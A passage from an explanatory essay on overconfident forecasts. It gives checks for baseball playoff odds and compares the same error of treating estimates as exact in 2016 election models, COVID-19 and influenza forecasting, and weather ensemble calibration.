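Corrections can also overlap. Suppose a forecaster adds uncertainty about team strength to a simulation and then recalibrates its output with a slope fitted to the old, fixed-strength odds. The slope already allowed for the missing uncertainty, so the forecaster has corrected the same fault twice. The recalibration should therefore come last, after these checks:

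1. Compare the probability with the team's preseason figure. If the two are close, as they were for the Dodgers in April 2026, look for any error in the player forecasts. If the probability has jumped since Opening Day, look at how much weight the early record gets.
2. Work out how well the forecast expects the team to play from now on, by subtracting its current wins from its projected wins and dividing by the games left. For the Padres in Cha's simulation, this gives .594. Twenty games should rarely move a baseball team's estimated strength more than about .025 from a good preseason projection.
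3. Check the spread of final win totals. The odds page at FanGraphs has a distribution mode that lists the 25th and 75th percentiles. After 20 games, luck alone puts them about 8 wins apart, and uncertainty about team strength should widen that to about 11.
4. Add up the chances in each league. This catches errors such as the Athletics' missing 24% in Cha's results.
5. Find a second forecast that uses different information, such as betting odds or season-to-date statistics. If the two differ widely in April, an average is usually safer than either.
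6. If the odds from past seasons are still too extreme, fit a slope for the same month and test it on seasons that played no part in the fitting. If the score doesn't improve there, leave the probabilities as they are.

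## The same error in election, epidemic and weather forecasts

Like season simulations, forecasts of elections, epidemics and weather have treated estimates as exact, whether polling averages, growth rates or the state of the atmosphere. Weather services routinely correct this error, but election and epidemic forecasters have had much less success.

### Polling error in the 2016 US election

Shortly before the November 2016 presidential election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance of beating Donald Trump, according to Nautilus' *The Devil in the Polling Data*. HuffPost gave her 98%. Sam Wang, a forecaster at Princeton, put her chance above 99%, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016).

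The forecasters used much the same polls, and Wang wrote afterwards on his site, the Princeton Election Consortium, that his margins between the candidates were very similar to FiveThirtyEight's. They differed in how far they thought the polls as a group might miss. Wang had assumed less than one percentage point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four. That difference is enough to explain the gap between their probabilities. If a candidate leads by two points and the typical error is one point, a bell curve gives a 98% chance of winning. With a typical error of four points, the chance is 69%.

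The polling average in an election forecast corresponds to estimated team strength in a playoff forecast. If 100 polls each typically miss by three points for unrelated reasons, their average typically misses by only 0.3 points. But if they also share an error of two points, perhaps because the same kinds of voter refuse to answer all of them, the average still misses by about two. Quanta Magazine (2016) reported that swing-state polls in 2016 overstated Clinton's support by two to six points, and the forecaster Drew Linzer noted on his site Votamatic that nearly all the state errors favoured her.

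Shared error matters even more when a candidate needs several states at once. On election morning, FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin, figures that Chance's *Epic Fail?* uses to discuss the problem. His chance of winning all three depends on how the polling errors are related:

| Polling errors in the three states | Chance that Trump wins all three |
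|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% |
| Three points shared, two points separate | about 8% |
| Entirely shared | 16.5% |

The state forecasts are identical in every row. (The middle row assumes bell curves.) Trump won all three states.

In *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection*, Volkening, Linder and colleagues (2018) simulated the 2016 election 10,000 times with random errors that were independent between states, and Trump won about 5% of the time. When they gave states with similar demographics similar errors, he won about 21%. They later found that a mistake in one file had matched states to the wrong demographic data. Correcting it barely changed the result, which suggests that whether states shared errors mattered much more than which states shared them.

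Natalie Jackson, who ran HuffPost's forecast, blamed the polls and defended the structure of her model. The polls' errors and the model's structure are hard to separate, because a model that allowed for a shared polling error of a few points wouldn't have reached 98%. Jackson had been reassured because the polls consistently showed Clinton ahead in the states Clinton needed, but polls with a shared error also agree with each other. She conceded that Silver had been right to warn about this. In *Election forecasting updating error*, the statistician Gelman (2016) described a similar mistake of his own. His model allowed for related errors in the state forecasts, but when he and a colleague updated it with early-voting tallies, they treated the errors in those tallies as unrelated and became almost certain of a Clinton win.

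One election can't show whether 71% was a better forecast than 98%, since both favoured the loser. The size of the polling miss is more informative. Wang put it at about two points, which should happen less than one time in 20 if the typical error is below one point. For 2020 he raised the typical error he assumed to two points. In a later post for the Princeton Election Consortium, he gave Clinton's election-eve chance as 93% and calculated that this change would have lowered it to 68%.

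More elaborate models estimate polling error along with public opinion. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021) describes one built for the 2020 election, which combined state polls, national polls and economic and political conditions. Its makers needed to know how polling errors in the 50 states were related. The states form 1,225 pairs, far too many to estimate from the available data, so they had to rely on strong assumptions.

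Election forecasts still depend on assumptions about shared polling error. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) ran a recent model as of two weeks before the 2016 election and added a polling error shared across states. The model's forecasts shifted in the same direction in every state, but by different amounts, partly because the model also relied on other evidence about each state's usual politics. If the real error were uniform, those differences would be wrong. Modellers now allow for shared error, but they still choose its size and pattern largely by judgement.

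### Growth rates in the first weeks of an epidemic

Early in an outbreak, forecasters have to estimate how fast cases are growing from a few weeks of counts. An error in the growth rate compounds daily, whereas an error in a team's estimated strength adds the same fraction of a win in every game. If 100 daily deaths grow by 20% a day, they reach about 1,280 after two weeks. At 25% a day, they reach about 2,270.

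King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, showed that a common method, fitting curves to the running total of cases, hides this uncertainty. They simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of reporting error, then estimated how many people each case infects at the start of an outbreak. Estimates from running totals were about right on average, but their 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

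Running totals make forecasts overconfident because each one includes all the earlier counts. A reporting error in the first week therefore stays in every later total, while the method treats each total as independent evidence. The totals also rise smoothly, which makes the data look less noisy than they are. The models also had no randomness in how the disease spread, so the uncertainty in their forecasts grew too slowly. King and colleagues recommended fitting models with random transmission to the separate weekly counts. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, suggests that using running totals had a large effect. The typical interval was about 85% narrower in studies that used them, although those studies also differed in other ways.

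Researchers tested COVID-19 forecasts on a much larger scale. White House officials cited early projections from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked IHME's next-day forecasts of deaths in each state, and *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked its forecasts for New York up to two weeks ahead. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) later compared many models over 79 weeks, along with a forecast that combined them. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the outcome. That share should be 95%.

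| Forecast of deaths | Period | Intervals containing the outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHME, next day, by state | 30 March to 2 April 2020 | 24–49% | Marchant and colleagues |
| IHME, New York | Late March 2020 | 54% | Chin and colleagues |
| Individual models, by state | April 2020 to October 2021 | 31–93% | Cramer and colleagues |
| Combined forecast, by state | April 2020 to October 2021 | 90% | Cramer and colleagues |

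IHME revised its model in April 2020 and widened the intervals. On the days that Marchant and colleagues checked, the next-day range contained the actual death count in 74% to 100% of states, but the central forecasts were no more accurate. New York's intervals spanned hundreds of deaths a day, and sometimes as many as 2,000. Drawing a baseball team's strength at random without first shrinking its record toward the average similarly widens the range without improving the central forecast. When IHME narrowed the intervals again in early May, the share of states with death counts inside them fell to 45%.

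### What combining epidemic models achieved

The combined COVID-19 forecast was the most accurate in the comparison by Cramer and colleagues. Its score, which penalises both misses and unnecessarily wide intervals, was 39% better than that of a simple forecast that deaths would stay at the latest week's level. It was rarely the best for any single prediction, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

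The way forecasts are combined also affects how certain the result is. Suppose one model expects 80 to 120 hospital admissions and another expects 180 to 220. Averaging the ends of the two ranges gives 130 to 170, which leaves out everything that either model expected. Mixing the models' probabilities gives a range of about 80 to 220, because it includes their disagreement in the uncertainty. In a comparison of influenza forecasts, *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* found that 95% intervals from mixed probabilities contained the outcome 96% of the time, compared with 78% to 81% for intervals made from the average or median of the models' ranges.

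Combining models helps less when they make the same mistake. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, examined about 9.7 million forecasts of case numbers. When cases rose quickly in three large waves, fewer than half of the 95% intervals contained the outcome. In November 2020, even the combined forecast's 95% intervals for the next week's cases contained the outcome less than half the time. After repeated failures of this kind, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. As with FanGraphs' daily odds, the forecasts far outnumbered the separate events they covered, which were only a few waves.

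Recent forecasts of seasonal illness have been better calibrated. The CDC combines influenza forecasts from about 30 teams. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, found that the combined forecast's 95% intervals for hospital admissions contained the outcome about 81% of the time in the 2022–23 season, and 91% to 92% in the next two. Giving more weight to models that had recently done well often helped, but the best weighting method changed from season to season. They couldn't carry the weights over from one year to the next because the teams' models changed, so each season they had to wait several weeks for new evidence.

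Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues judged England's official forecasts well calibrated in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (2026). The combined influenza forecasts scored 58% better than the individual models on average, but for COVID-19 the gain was only 2%. Intervals can also be too wide. In New Zealand, 95% intervals contained the outcome 99.6% of the time for influenza and 98.2% for RSV, another respiratory virus, according to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026).

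### Weather simulations that vary too little

Weather services run a forecast many times with small differences, and call the set of runs an ensemble. The starting state of the atmosphere is the closest match to team strength, because nobody can measure it exactly and the rest of the forecast depends on it. With 50 well-calibrated runs, the real weather should fall outside the range of the runs about 4% of the time. If the runs are too similar, this happens more often.

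Forecasts from the AI weather model in *FourCastNet 3* (2025) have about the right spread overall but somewhat too little between 24 and 200 hours ahead. A suspected cause is that the model doesn't vary the starting state of the atmosphere, which would make it much like a fixed-strength simulation. For rainfall several weeks ahead, *SimCast-S2S* (2026) found too little spread both in its own AI model and in forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

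The standard correction replaces the set of runs with a bell curve. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) describes the method, which dates from 2005. In its simplest form,

mean = a + b × (average of the runs)

variance = c + d × (variance of the runs)

Forecasters choose the four constants that would have given the best scores on past forecasts. The constant c adds uncertainty that the runs leave out. Suppose the runs average 2°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. The chance of a temperature below freezing is then about 2%, but it rises to 9% if past errors show that the standard deviation should be 1.5°C.

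This works well in practice. Baran and Lakatos (2025), in *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts*, corrected ECMWF wind forecasts made on a fine grid, a coarse grid, and mixtures of the two. Every corrected version was better calibrated and more accurate than the uncorrected forecasts, and the correction removed much of the difference between the grids. *Xaurora* (2026) widened the spread of an AI model's forecasts by an amount that depended on the quantity being forecast and how far ahead the forecast was. Scores improved by up to 15%, with the largest gains at short range, where the runs had been most alike.

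When runs vary less than the forecast errors, that is usually a sign that they need more spread, but *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) gives an example in which the correct adjustment reduced the spread. The forecasts strayed too far from average conditions, so pulling every run towards the average reduced the errors by more than it reduced the spread. Cha's baseball forecasts had a similar fault, and shrinkage was the better correction there too.

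### Why season forecasters can't copy the weather services

Weather services get the results of their forecasts within days. A service that makes one forecast a day for 500 places collects more than 180,000 results a year for each forecast range. Many of these results are related, because nearby places and consecutive days have similar weather. There are still enough to correct tomorrow's forecast separately from next week's.

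A baseball forecaster correcting April's playoff odds gets only 30 results a year, so it takes 12 seasons to collect as many as one weather station provides in a year. By then, the number of playoff places and the projection systems have probably changed. Logistic recalibration is therefore less reliable for early playoff odds than similar corrections are for weather forecasts.

Checking forecasts of single baseball games doesn't reveal the overconfidence, even with 2,430 results a year. If a team's strength is equally likely to be .490 or .590, a forecast of .540 for each game will be right on average, and the overconfidence appears only when the games are added up.

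Forecasters can measure the uncertainty about team strength better from win totals than by learning a correction from the few teams that qualify each year. They can compare preseason projections with final records and subtract the variance due to luck. If the remaining uncertainty is .042, about what the ZiPS projections imply, ten seasons of win totals would measure it to within about .003 (treating the teams as independent). Forecasters can then draw team strengths with that much variation in the simulation.
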